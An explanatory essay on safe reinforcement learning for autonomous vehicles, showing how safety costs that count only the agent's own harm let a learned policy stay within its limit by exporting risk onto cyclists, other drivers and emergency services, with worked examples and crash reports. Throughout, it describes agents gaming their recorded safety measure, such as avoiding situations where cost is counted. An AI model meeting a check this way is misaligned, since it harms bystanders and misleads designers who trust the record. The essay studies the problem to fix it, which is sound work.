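# AI agents that meet their own safety limits by shifting risk onto others

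## What a safety constraint counts, and whose safety it leaves out

Engineers often train robots, self-driving cars and other autonomous machines to do a task well while keeping some measure of danger below a fixed limit. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to do both. Many designers choose a measure that records only what happens to the machine itself. The machine can then stay within its limit by shifting danger onto the people and vehicles around it instead of reducing it. Most of the evidence comes from road traffic, where vehicles constantly pass risk to one another and regulators and insurers keep some record of the results.

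Suppose a grey car is driving in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road when a ladder falls off a truck ahead. The grey car moves into the middle lane, clears the ladder and drives on undamaged. The driver of a blue car coming up behind in the middle lane has no room to brake, swerves into the left lane and hits a van. The grey car's log shows a good manoeuvre, with no contact and a safe distance to the ladder.

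Something like this may have happened in San Francisco in June 2022. The self-driving taxi company Waymo told the US road-safety regulator in a crash report (NHTSA, 2022) that one of its cars was merging onto a road as a passenger car approached from behind. The passenger car moved into the lane to its left, where a pickup truck was travelling, and went around the Waymo car. The passenger car's driver later claimed injuries from contact with the pickup and blamed the Waymo car. Waymo had no data showing contact between any of the three vehicles, and learned of the alleged injuries from an insurance claim the following month. The Waymo car's record of its own safety would look much the same whether or not the other two vehicles touched.

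### The constrained Markov decision process

The grey car is the *ego agent*, the agent whose behaviour someone is designing or judging. Its *policy* is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each situation. At each step, a *reward* measures progress on the task, such as metres covered towards the destination, and a *safety cost* measures harm or danger. The *limit* is the largest total safety cost the designer will accept.

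The standard model that ties these together is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace it to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. With a single cost it reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

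The policy is $\pi$. The state $s_t$ describes the situation at time $t$ (positions, speeds, the road), and $a_t$ is the action the agent takes. $R$ is the reward and $C$ the safety cost. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the ways events could unfold while the agent follows $\pi$, so $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward and $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost, which has the limit $d$. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy that satisfies the inequality is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward.

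Suppose $C$ equals 1 at a collision and 0 otherwise, a trip ends at its first collision, and discounting is negligible. A limit of 0.001 then permits an average of one collision per thousand trips. Because an average limit allows occasional collisions, some researchers impose a stricter condition that must hold at every moment. Kushwaha and colleagues' example for driving is a minimum distance between the car and anything it might hit. The grey car could satisfy that condition too, because the condition doesn't include the distance between the blue car and the van.

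The designer chooses what $C$ measures. Altman's results on optimal policies hold for any choice, and the usual training algorithms, which put an adjustable weight on each unit of cost (the Lagrange multiplier), can be applied to any choice. A harm that $C$ omits does not count against the policy, so the optimisation will favour causing it if that brings more reward or a lower recorded cost. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), which concerns a different kind of AI system, adopts a broader definition: a system is safe to the extent that it is "unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms". A policy that habitually drives like the grey car can satisfy $J_C(\pi)\le d$ and still fail that definition.

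### Whose harm the cost can record

$C_{\text{ego}}$ is the harm or danger to the ego agent, and $C_1, C_2, \dots$ are the harm or danger to each of the other parties. A designer who puts only $C_{\text{ego}}$ into the formula has chosen a *self-referenced cost*. Since a CMDP can have several constraints, the designer can instead give each other party its own cost and limit, or set a single limit on the sum, $C_{\text{ego}}+C_1+C_2+\dots$, which counts a unit of harm equally no matter who bears it. However, a policy can lower the sum by shifting a great deal of risk onto one person.

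Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, wrote two versions of the cost for a simulated car driving among recorded real traffic. Their "selfish" version averages the risks to the ego vehicle and nothing else. Their "ethical" version takes the average risk over all road users and adds a penalty for unequal risks and another for the worst single harm, which partly answers the weakness of a plain sum. Risk in both is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm to a road user A in a collision with B rises with the change in A's velocity:

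$$\text{change in A's velocity}=\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\times u$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the two masses, and $u$ is the parties' relative speed, which depends on each one's speed and the angle between their directions of travel. Because of the fraction in front, the harm falls mostly on the lighter party. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle at a relative speed of 36 km/h, the car's velocity changes by about 2 km/h and the cyclist's by about 34 km/h. A cost based on the car's side of that collision would be very small.

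In *BAP-SRL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do measure harm from the car's side. The risk term in their planner for busy intersections, which they tested in simulation, measures harm by the ego vehicle's change in velocity. They offset this in two ways. Any collision incurs a separate, heavy penalty no matter who is harmed, and constraints that concern pedestrians and cyclists start with a higher priority than those that concern other cars. The vehicle behind, which is the blue car in the ladder example, gets the lowest starting priority.

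A real collision shows why it matters to count contact separately. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) reports that a test driver took the wheel and steered away from an encroaching car, into a lane where a motorcyclist had just moved up to pass. The car's rear bumper hit the motorcycle and injured the rider. Because a human was driving, the case is not evidence about any learned policy, but a safety measure based on jolts to the car would have rated the collision as minor, while a separate count of contact would have registered it.

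Other work comes closer to a cost that measures only harm to the agent itself. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, justify a limit of zero on unsafe states on the grounds that a robot could be severely damaged. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), the cost is zero while the ego car remains inside a learned set of safe states, rises once it leaves, and levels off at one. The state contains the car's own motion and its position relative to the obstacle. A swerve that clears the obstacle, keeps the car stable and stays on the road has zero cost, regardless of its effect on traffic behind.

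Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning also mostly define safety in terms of the agent itself. *CRAX* (2026) uses five types of constraint: running into hazards, going too fast, rising too high, touching the ground with a restricted limb, and leaving a permitted region. All of them concern the agent's own body, speed or position. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) has similar penalties, plus one for touching or displacing vases. That penalty covers objects other than the agent, but only when the agent touches or moves them.

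A safety constraint that counts harm to other people can still miss the ladder example. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that planners have assessed risk almost exclusively from the automated car's side, and that lowering it there may raise it for others. They define an egoistic cost, an altruistic cost and a collective cost that averages the two. Yet they leave out collisions that don't involve the automated car, and Li and Okhrin likewise compute risk only for pairs that include it. Neither scheme would therefore count the blue car hitting the van against the grey car. Both might still discourage the lane change, because the blue car was briefly in danger of hitting the grey one.

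Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, get similar partial protection from a different safety measure. They train several simulated cars to merge together in traffic that includes human drivers, and count a short time to collision with the nearest vehicle in front and behind against each car. The rear measurement would register the blue car as it closed in, but not after the blue car pulled out to the left. Each controlled car has its own safety limit, but the human-driven vehicles have none. Teng and colleagues note the central difficulty, that the vehicle exposed to a risk need not be its source.

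### Shifting risk and reducing it

*Exported risk* is the increase in other parties' expected harm that results from what the ego agent does to lower its own safety cost. To put a number on it, let $H_j(\pi)$ be the expected harm to party $j$ when the ego agent follows policy $\pi$, and let $\pi_0$ be a baseline policy without the self-protective behaviour in question. Then

$$X(\pi,\pi_0)=\sum_{j}\big[H_j(\pi)-H_j(\pi_0)\big]$$

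where the sum runs over everyone except the ego agent. A positive $X$ means that the others are worse off.

The number can't be interpreted without a baseline. The grey car's swerve probably exports risk compared with braking hard in its own lane, but it may well protect the blue car and the van compared with ploughing into the ladder and spinning across three lanes. Teng and colleagues use a safe reference policy as their baseline and count only the risk above what that policy would produce. The dispute over which baseline is right is a dispute about causation.

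$X$ should be read alongside the change in the ego agent's own expected harm. If that harm falls while nobody else's rises, the agent has *reduced* risk, as it usually does by slowing down early on a wet road. If it falls while $X$ is positive, the agent has *shifted* at least part of the risk to others. When $X$ equals the reduction in the agent's own harm, the manoeuvre has only changed who gets hurt, and when $X$ is larger, the road has become more dangerous. A self-referenced cost falls in all these cases because it measures only the ego agent's harm. An improving safety record is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe for anyone else.

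Exported risk has a different cause from an ordinary side effect, though the two are easy to confuse. A side effect is any unwanted change an agent makes while pursuing its goal, such as a robot knocking over a vase on the shortest path. Exported risk comes from the agent's efforts to satisfy its safety constraint, rather than to earn reward. In principle, one could tell them apart by retraining the agent without the limit. The robot would still break vases, but harm caused by staying within the limit should shrink. The remedies also differ, because tightening a limit on the agent's own danger doesn't protect the vases and can make exported risk worse.

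A positive $X$ can also be part of a fair trade. If the grey car had braked hard for the ladder, the driver behind it would have faced a small added risk of a rear-end collision, while the grey car's occupants would have escaped a much larger danger. Total expected harm would have fallen. Few drivers would object, partly because every driver is sometimes in front and sometimes behind. Whether anyone has a complaint about exported risk depends on the total harm and on how the losses are spread. The same fall in total harm would seem less fair if cyclists always bore the added risk and people in cars always benefited.

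Some crashes near an ego agent are caused by other people. Waymo reported an allegation of one such crash to NHTSA (2025). In October 2025, one of its cars stopped in its lane with the indicator on, waiting to move into a left-turn lane. A car stopped behind it, an SUV stopped behind that car, and another SUV then hit the stopped SUV. Two drivers had managed to stop, which suggests that the last one was following too fast or not looking. But stopping in a through lane may also make such crashes more frequent. Exported risk is a difference between expected harms, so a single crash cannot show whether the Waymo car exported any. That would require comparing the rate of collisions behind cars that stop like this with the rate behind cars that give up the turn and continue to the next junction.

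### Why designers use self-referenced costs

The most obvious reason a safety constraint leaves out third parties is a lack of data on harm to them. A car measures its own speed, position and contacts many times a second, but it collects little information about how heavy a nearby vehicle is or who is in it. It may also be well down the road before a crash behind it is over. Written records often lack the missing detail. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, scored how well 970 reports of self-driving car crashes in California captured what had happened. The reports averaged 0.97 for the broad context of a crash and 0.48 for the fine detail. A designer who wanted to train on harm to third parties would have to estimate much of it.

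Liability gives designers a similar incentive, though a weaker one than it first appears. *San Francisco*, a trade-press report in Highways News on a fatal crash, counted about 30 collisions with some injury involving Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo attributed nearly all of them to human drivers and expected to pay liability claims for two. A company that budgets this way has reason to care most about crashes in which its own car makes contact and looks to be at fault. But liability insurance pays for harm to other people, and Waymo faced the 2022 San Francisco claim even though nothing had touched its car. So the law gives designers some reason to consider harm to people outside the ego vehicle, at least where somebody can connect that harm to the vehicle.

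The remaining reason is that passengers pay the company for a safe arrival, while the driver two cars back pays it nothing. That probably influences what companies measure, but this is an inference from who pays, not a measured effect.

The US regulator, NHTSA, uses a wider definition. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts a vehicle as involved in a crash if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to another vehicle's impact, for example by steering or braking, even if nothing hits it. Injuries count whether or not the injured person was inside the automated vehicle. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept this definition despite concerns from some commenters. It also kept a broad definition of notice, under which a company must act on claims, lawsuits and media reports as well as its vehicles' own data.

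That definition covers the grey car if someone complains or a camera catches the crash. It does not cover the near-miss, when the left lane is empty and the blue car swerves without hitting anything. NHTSA does not require companies to report near-misses, reasoning that this would add to their burden. Only the crash can leave a record, even though the grey car's policy is equally dangerous in both cases.

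## How a limit on an agent's own risk can raise the risk of others

Many of the algorithms that train an agent under a safety limit turn the limit into a price. They replace the constrained problem with a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ converts units of safety cost into units of reward. At $\lambda=2$, avoiding one unit of cost is worth giving up two units of reward. For any fixed $\lambda$, finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward at each step changed from $R$ to $R-\lambda C$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that safety is "not merely another reward term", since a violation may be rare but catastrophic. Within one round of training, the Lagrangian method does treat safety as a reward term, but unlike a fixed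 penalty, $\lambda$ changes between rounds.

After each round the algorithm estimates the current policy's cost and updates the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast the multiplier on the cost changes. The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the cost is under it. Lian and colleagues start their multipliers at 0.001 with a step size of 0.035, so if a policy exceeded its limit by one unit every round, the multiplier would pass 1 after 29 rounds. Under suitable mathematical conditions, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain, the best multiplier leads to the best policy within the limit. A high final multiplier means the agent is giving up a lot of reward to keep its cost down.

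If $C$ is a self-referenced cost, neither the Lagrangian nor the update includes harm to other people. Two policies with the same reward and the same cost to the agent get the same score, even if one injures ten times as many cyclists.

A designer can instead use the reward to account for harm to other people. Li and Okhrin partly do this. Their simulated car loses 10 points for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, even when its safety cost counts only its own risk. But these penalties apply only to collisions involving the car itself, and they are fixed, so they don't rise when too many people get hurt.

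### A lane change with invented numbers

Suppose a car comes up behind a van stopped in its lane. The car can slow down and then change lanes, change lanes at once, or wait behind the van. The numbers below are invented. Risk means expected harm per 10,000 such encounters.

| Choice | Reward | Own risk | Others' risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, then change lane | 10 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
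| Change at once | 8 | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Wait | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Slowing before changing lanes gives drivers in the next lane time to react, but exposes the car for a few seconds to traffic coming up behind it. Waiting exposes the car for the longest time. Changing lanes at once ends that exposure but cuts in front of another driver.

With a limit of 2 on the car's own risk, all three choices are allowed. The car slows first because that earns the most reward, and total risk is 2.5. The penalty on the car's own risk falls to zero because the limit doesn't change what the car chooses.

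The designer now lowers the limit on the car's own risk to 1, hoping to make the car safer. If the car must make the same choice every time, only changing at once is feasible. The car's own risk falls by two-thirds, from 1.5 to 0.5, but the others' risk rises from 1 to 6. With slowing as the baseline, the exported risk is 5, five times the reduction in the car's own risk, and total risk rises from 2.5 to 6.5.

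The result is less extreme if the car may randomise. It slows in half of the encounters and changes at once in the other half, so its own risk averages exactly 1 and its reward averages 9. The others' risk is 3.5 and the total is 4.5. This mixture is optimal when the penalty per unit of the car's own risk is $\lambda=2$. Slowing then scores $10-2\times1.5=7$, changing at once scores $8-2\times0.5=7$, and waiting scores $4-2\times2=0$. Slowing scores highest at a lower penalty, and changing at once scores highest at a higher one. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise because a mixture can reach a limit exactly when no single choice does.

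None of these calculations included the risk to others. If changing at once carried a risk to others of 60 instead of 6, the price, the mixture and the car's own record would be the same.

In practice, training may not settle on the mixture. When the multiplier is just below 2, the car slows, $C$ exceeds the limit and the multiplier rises. When it is just above 2, the car changes at once, $C$ drops below the limit and the multiplier falls again. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation as a widely recognised problem even for methods with one multiplier. One remedy adjusts the multiplier with a feedback controller like those that hold a machine at a set speed. Another adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation and acts immediately. Both steady training without changing what $C$ measures.

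Because of the oscillation, it also matters which policy the engineers keep. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) point out in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* that a common way of adding up violations lets rounds under the limit cancel out rounds over it. A careful engineer would reject that method and save a policy that meets the limit by itself. In the lane-change example, that could easily be the policy that always changes lanes immediately.

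A stricter kind of limit has the same effect. In *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024) rightly object that a limit on average cost allows dangerous behaviour in rare situations. They instead apply the limit to the expected future cost of every action the policy might take, in every situation it can reach. Their method at least halved constraint violations in a driving simulator. But if the cost in the lane-change example is the car's own risk, their condition forbids the car from ever slowing, because its own risk is 1.5 each time it slows. The car must always change lanes at once, and total risk rises from 4.5 back to 6.5.

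Limiting total risk instead solves the problem. A limit of 3 rules out changing at once but allows both slowing and waiting, and the car slows because that earns more. It has no reason to randomise. The limit still has to be chosen carefully, since a limit of 2 would leave the car with no feasible choice.

### When self-protection protects other people too

The example depends on the risk to others rising as the car's own risk falls. Often the two risks fall together, because a collision involves both parties. A car that keeps a longer gap lowers the risk of a crash for both itself and the driver in front.

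Let $p$ be the expected number of collisions that involve the ego agent. Let $h_e$ be the average harm to the ego agent in those collisions and $h_o$ the average harm to the other parties. Let $q$ be the others' expected harm from accidents that the ego agent influences without being part of them. Then

$$\text{own risk}=p\,h_e,\qquad \text{others' risk}=p\,h_o+q$$

If $q$ is zero and $h_o$ is never more than $k$ times $h_e$, the others' risk is at most $k$ times the agent's own, so limiting the agent's risk to $d$ also limits the others' risk to $kd$. This is the *symmetry condition*. For two similar cars, $k$ is near 1 and the limit protects others nearly as well as it protects the agent, but for a car and a pedestrian, $k$ is large and the limit guarantees very little.

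Li and Okhrin's experiment gives some evidence that the symmetry can hold well enough for a limit on a driver's own risk to protect others too. They tested their trained drivers on 75 recorded traffic scenes not used in training. A driver with no safety cost had an average risk of 0.082 to itself and 0.398 to others. Their full method with the selfish cost, at the strictest limit, reduced these to 0.041 and 0.099. With the ethical cost, the figures were 0.029 and 0.071. Li and Okhrin attribute the benefit to others to smoother and safer trajectories.

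The full method also changed how the agent learned, so a fairer comparison keeps the learner the same and only adds the selfish cost as a penalty. In that comparison, the risk to others fell from 0.398 to 0.164. The selfish cost therefore shifted no risk onto others here compared with a driver that has no safety cost, though it did compared with the ethical driver.

This evidence has three weaknesses. As the selfish limit tightened, the others' risk rose from 0.119 at the loosest limit to 0.157 at the middle one, then fell to 0.099 at the strictest, with wide variation between scenes. The selfish driver still lost reward for hitting people, so it wasn't purely selfish. Because the risk measure leaves out accidents among third parties, $q$ is in effect zero.

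The symmetry fails when the two parties suffer unequal harm. The agent can then lower $p\,h_e$ by having collisions that hurt it less, which reduces $h_e$ while $p$ stays the same or even rises. When the car in the earlier example hit a cyclist, its velocity changed by about 6 per cent of their relative speed. If it hit an 18,500 kg truck, the change would be about 92 per cent. If the cost is proportional to the car's change in velocity, hitting sixteen cyclists has about the same cost as hitting one truck at the same relative speed. Counting every contact as 1 removes this incentive to hit cyclists rather than trucks, but it also gives a cyclist's death the same weight as a dented bumper.

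A limit on an agent's own risk can also fail when the agent and the people around it have different information. If a self-driving car heads towards a gap and plans to brake at the last moment, its planning system may correctly compute a small chance of collision. A driver in the next lane doesn't know the plan and can't rule out that the car will keep going, so they may brake hard or swerve, and that reaction creates the danger. The planning system can also lack information about the driver, for example when its plan relies on the driver having seen the car.

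The remaining failure, $q$ in the formula, is an accident among third parties, such as the blue car hitting the van. An agent can lower $p$ in ways that raise $q$, and a self-referenced cost reflects only the drop in $p$.

### Ways of passing the risk on

An agent can lower its own risk by avoiding a danger in a way that shifts it onto somebody else. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) discusses a car that positions itself farther from a large truck and closer to a small car. The aim is net safety, since a crash with the small car would presumably do less harm overall. A car designed to limit only its own risk would make the same move, and would still make it if a motorcyclist were in the small car's place. If the neighbouring vehicle protects itself in the same way, the two may push the danger back and forth, with little gain to either.

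A hazard can also change form when it is shifted onto others. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine a car that rolls through stop signs whenever it judges the junction to be clear. This might reduce how often the car is hit from behind, but it adds danger for any pedestrian the car hasn't detected. The paper also cites the recall of a real driving system that its manufacturer had programmed to roll through stops at up to 5.6 mph. People wrote that rule, so it isn't evidence of what a learned safety limit would produce, but a limit on the car's own crashes could favour similar behaviour.

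**Surprising others.** Sharp braking or a sudden swerve can clear the ego agent's path while leaving others less time to respond. Koopman and Widen give "phantom" braking, in which a car brakes for a hazard that isn't there, as an example of a car being safe in the narrow sense of not hitting things while making the road worse for others. In one of Li and Okhrin's simulated left turns, the driver with no safety cost gave way to an oncoming car, but so late that the two were 0.4 seconds from colliding. Because they didn't touch, a cost that counted only contact would have been zero for that turn, however the other driver might have reacted in fright.

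Lian and colleagues simulated a harder case, in which a cyclist may run a red light in front of the ego car while another vehicle follows one metre behind. Braking for the cyclist risks a rear-end crash, so the two constraints can pull the policy in opposite directions and cancel each other's effect on learning. Their method gives more weight to whichever constraint looks critical at that moment. With it, collisions occurred in 9 per cent of test runs, compared with 23 per cent for a standard Lagrangian method and 44 per cent for an unconstrained learner.

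The ride also became rougher. Average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 4.66 m/s³, compared with 3.29 for the standard Lagrangian method. Lian and colleagues attribute this to necessary braking. The rougher ride looks well worth accepting for the sake of the road users in the test. These include the vehicle one metre behind, since the test counts a crash into the ego car as a collision. Vehicles farther back aren't included, so the experiment can't show whether sharper braking caused trouble for them.

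Other people also adapt to how an agent drives. Ganguly and colleagues criticise the usual constrained model for assuming that only the agent determines what happens next. In their merging example, an aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block, while hesitation may prompt drivers to speed up and close the gap. The researchers train the agent against an imagined adversary that controls the outside actors and tries to reduce both the agent's reward and its safety. This should make the agent better at handling what other drivers do. But if the constraint covers only the agent's own harm, the training treats other drivers as threats and gives the agent no reason to avoid frightening them.

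A car that stops to limit its own risk can endanger others. Emergency braking is the usual backup action in methods that override unsafe choices, according to Lian and colleagues. The planner in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) brakes hard by default when the junction is empty, and the paper describes this as always safe in the scenario it studies. Hard braking would not be safe with another vehicle one metre behind. But a stationary car can't run into anything, so a cost function that counts the collisions a car causes will often assign a low value to stopping.

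Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that stopped to avoid a crash in situations they couldn't handle, and so held up emergency vehicles. The San Francisco fire department had reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody had definitively shown that any of these cases harmed a person, but each took time or attention away from an emergency. The person at risk may be a patient several streets away, and a measure of risk based on collisions or distances between vehicles wouldn't include harm to that patient.

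That kind of harm is very hard to predict, so Koopman and Widen suggest direct rules on behaviour instead. One is to leave the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with its lights and siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software estimates. Another is to keep robotaxis off a road where one has already got stuck. Rules like these need exceptions. In another case Koopman and Widen describe, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and stopped. It then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. Staying where it was would have been much safer.

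An agent may keep its recorded cost low by ending or avoiding the situations in which cost is recorded. *Prediction-aware and Reinforcement Learning based Altruistic Cooperative Driving* (2022) remarks that the only complete guarantee of safety is not to drive. An agent rewarded for making progress won't stop driving, but it may favour situations that its cost doesn't cover. For example, Lian and colleagues' estimate of collision probability is zero whenever the time to collision is above 1.5 seconds, so a manoeuvre can be dangerous to someone while adding nothing to that part of the cost. Some cut-off like this is hard to avoid, and below it the estimate rises smoothly.

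Another of Li and Okhrin's scenes shows how quickly such a measure can stop registering danger. The ego car was following a cyclist on a narrow two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. When the driver with no safety cost angled away from the cyclist, the time to collision became infinite because their paths no longer crossed. The car then overtook with an uncomfortably small gap. The measure played no part in this driver's training, so the driver wasn't exploiting it. But a driver with a limit on that measure alone could have done the same thing without it counting against the limit.

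Records can also miss crashes that happen after they end. A simulation run often stops once the ego agent reaches its goal, so a crash that develops behind it a few seconds later isn't counted. On real roads, a driving system might hand control to a person just before an impact, and a record of crashes "under automation" would then omit that impact. NHTSA's reporting order would include it, because the order covers any crash in which the system was engaged at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. An attempt to engage the system counts even if it failed.

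A toy experiment shows that a remedy of this kind may have to target each unwanted behavior separately. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a simulated cleaner can raise its measured score by covering dirt, or by picking dirt up and never delivering it. The fix gives each trick its own safety cost. The designers had to know both tricks before they could write these costs, which would not have covered a third trick. No bystander gets hurt in the experiment, so it is only an analogy for shifting risk onto others, but a designer who penalizes known ways of endangering others faces the same difficulty.

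### Several learners with one cost each

When several agents learn together, giving each its own limit seems to solve much of the problem, since one agent's exported risk turns up in another agent's cost. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard definitions. There are $n$ agents, which share one reward. Agent $i$ has its own safety cost $C^i(s,\mathbf{a})$, where $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of all the agents' actions, and its own limit, written here as $d_i$. The agents look for a joint policy that earns the most reward subject to

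$$J_C^i(\pi)\le d_i\quad\text{for every agent } i=1,\dots,n$$

and the *team cost* is the sum $J_C(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_C^i(\pi)$.

Each car's risk depends on every car's actions, so a car that cuts in can push the car behind it over its limit. Teng and colleagues account for this in their method for cooperative driving. For each controlled car, they estimate how far a given combination of actions would raise its risk above the average under current behaviour. They then keep its predicted risk below the limit, with one margin for errors in the estimate and another in reserve. A merge that endangers another controlled car therefore counts against that car's limit, even if the merging car is safe.

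This works for all the listed agents, but they don't include a cyclist. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two automated cars meet beside a cyclist on a narrow street, and each car has a risk limit of 1. If both cars slow down and squeeze past each other, each has a risk of 1.2 and the cyclist has 0.5, so both cars break their limits. If both swing wide to avoid each other, each car's risk drops to 0.6 and the cyclist's rises to 4. Both cars then meet their limits, and the team cost, which counts only the cars, halves from 2.4 to 1.2. But total risk, including the cyclist's, rises from 2.9 to 5.2.

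Every safety graph from that training run would look good, because the cyclist has no cost function, and so no limit that could be broken and no multiplier that would rise in response. Algorithms that enforce a separate limit for each agent, such as Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimization (MACPO), do not solve this problem when a party has no limit.

However, the designer can also limit the risk to a party that isn't a learner. The simulation's positions and speeds could be used to compute the cyclist's risk, which could then be given a limit of 1 as well. Swinging wide would break that limit, so the cars would have to find something else, such as one waiting for the other. This might bring each car's risk to 0.9 and the cyclist's to 0.6, with some delay.

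An older simulation, in *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021), shows something similar with rewards instead of safety limits. A human-driven car has to merge onto a highway among automated cars. When the automated cars each counted only their own benefit, they didn't let the human-driven car merge safely. When they also gave weight to other vehicles' benefit, they opened a gap, and collisions fell significantly. This suggests that a group of learners can neglect a driver whose outcome counts for none of them, though the experiment didn't test a limit on an agent's own risk.

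A single limit on the team cost ignores how risk is divided between agents, which separate limits take into account. Risks of 1 and 1 add up to the same team cost as risks of 0.1 and 1.9. If the uneven split earns more reward, the best policy will always produce it.

Including bystanders in the sum would make their harm count, but the total might still not show who suffers it. Koopman and Widen give a hypothetical case in which automated driving halves all road deaths while the number of pedestrians killed doubles. If 100 people died each year before the change and 20 of them were pedestrians, 50 would die after it, and 40 of those would be pedestrians. The total would show only the improvement. With a separate limit for pedestrians, the designer could detect the rise in their deaths, but would have to estimate harm to a group that changes from street to street and decide how much of it is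 acceptable.

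## Why self-protecting agents end up with too much protection

One designer trained both cars on the narrow street and could have given the cyclist a limit too. But on most streets the vehicles belong to different owners, and each owner decides how much protection to buy or program without consulting the others. Economists have studied such decisions since at least the 1980s, mostly with examples from pollution, crime and fire. They found that separate decisions can produce too much protection or too little, depending on where the hazard goes.

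*The Transferability and Depletability of Externalities* (Bird, 1987) describes a person, A, who throws rubbish over a fence into B's garden. When B builds the fence higher, A throws the same amount of rubbish into C's garden instead. B can also pass a nuisance on directly. If acid rain falls on B's garden, B could cover the garden with a plastic sheet so that the rain runs onto C's land. Spreading lime on the soil would counteract the acid without sending any to C. Bird calls a nuisance transferable if the person who receives it can pass it to someone else, and treats the fence and the sheet as equivalent because C ends up with the pollution either way.

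### Transferring a hazard and filtering it

*Transferable protection* moves a hazard to someone else, as the plastic sheet does. A heavy car does this too, because its weight protects the people inside partly by putting people in lighter vehicles at greater risk. *Filterable protection* reduces the hazard for everyone. One example is a filter on the chimney that causes the acid rain.

Shogren and Crocker (1991), in *Cooperative and noncooperative protection against transferable and filterable externalities*, compared agents that choose their protection separately with agents that choose it together. In both cases, the hazard already exists and the agents can spend resources to protect themselves from it. An agent acting alone considers only its own losses and costs. Shogren and Crocker showed that such agents protect themselves more than they would under a binding agreement if protection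 transfers the hazard, and less if it filters the hazard.

Two small games with invented numbers show why. Agents A and B each start with an expected loss of 4. In the transfer game, protection costs 1 and moves 2 units of expected loss from the agent that buys it to the other. In the filter game, protection costs 3 and reduces each agent's expected loss by 2. The table gives each agent's expected loss plus its spending on protection, so lower numbers are better.

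| Who protects | Transfer game: A, B | Filter game: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Only A | 3, 6 | 5, 2 |
| Both | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

In the transfer game, A does better by protecting whether or not B does. Protecting lowers A's total from 4 to 3 if B doesn't protect, and from 6 to 5 if B does. Protecting is therefore A's *dominant* choice, and B's as well, since the game is symmetric. Both end up at 5 instead of the 4 they would have if neither protected, because the two transfers cancel out and protecting adds 1 to each agent's total.

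In the filter game, not protecting is the dominant strategy. Protecting adds 3 to A's loss and removes only 2, so A is better off leaving the job to B, and B reasons the same way about A. Each ends up with a loss of 4, although each would have lost only 3 if both had protected.

The general rule is short. Let $b$ be the amount by which protection lowers the agent's own expected loss, $c$ its cost, and $e$ the resulting change in everyone else's expected loss. The agent protects itself if

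$$b>c,\qquad\text{but the group gains only if}\qquad b-e>c.$$

The quantity $e$ is the exported risk $X$ from earlier, measured relative to no protection. In the transfer game, $b$ and $e$ are both 2, so protection is worth 2 to the agent and nothing to the group. In the filter game, $e$ is −2, so protection is worth 2 to the agent and 4 to the group.

Real agents are seldom as evenly matched as A and B. Shogren and Crocker found that overprotection gets worse if a more powerful agent can commit to its level of protection first. One likely reason is that a large early commitment can persuade a weaker agent that competing isn't worthwhile. In the laboratory contest reported in *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992), stronger players who moved first put in more effort than the theory predicts for simultaneous moves. Weaker players often, though not always, gave the best response,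 and the players together used up significantly more of the prize's value. The players were competing for a prize and had no hazard to pass on, so the experiment supports the reasoning about first movers but doesn't test risk transfer.

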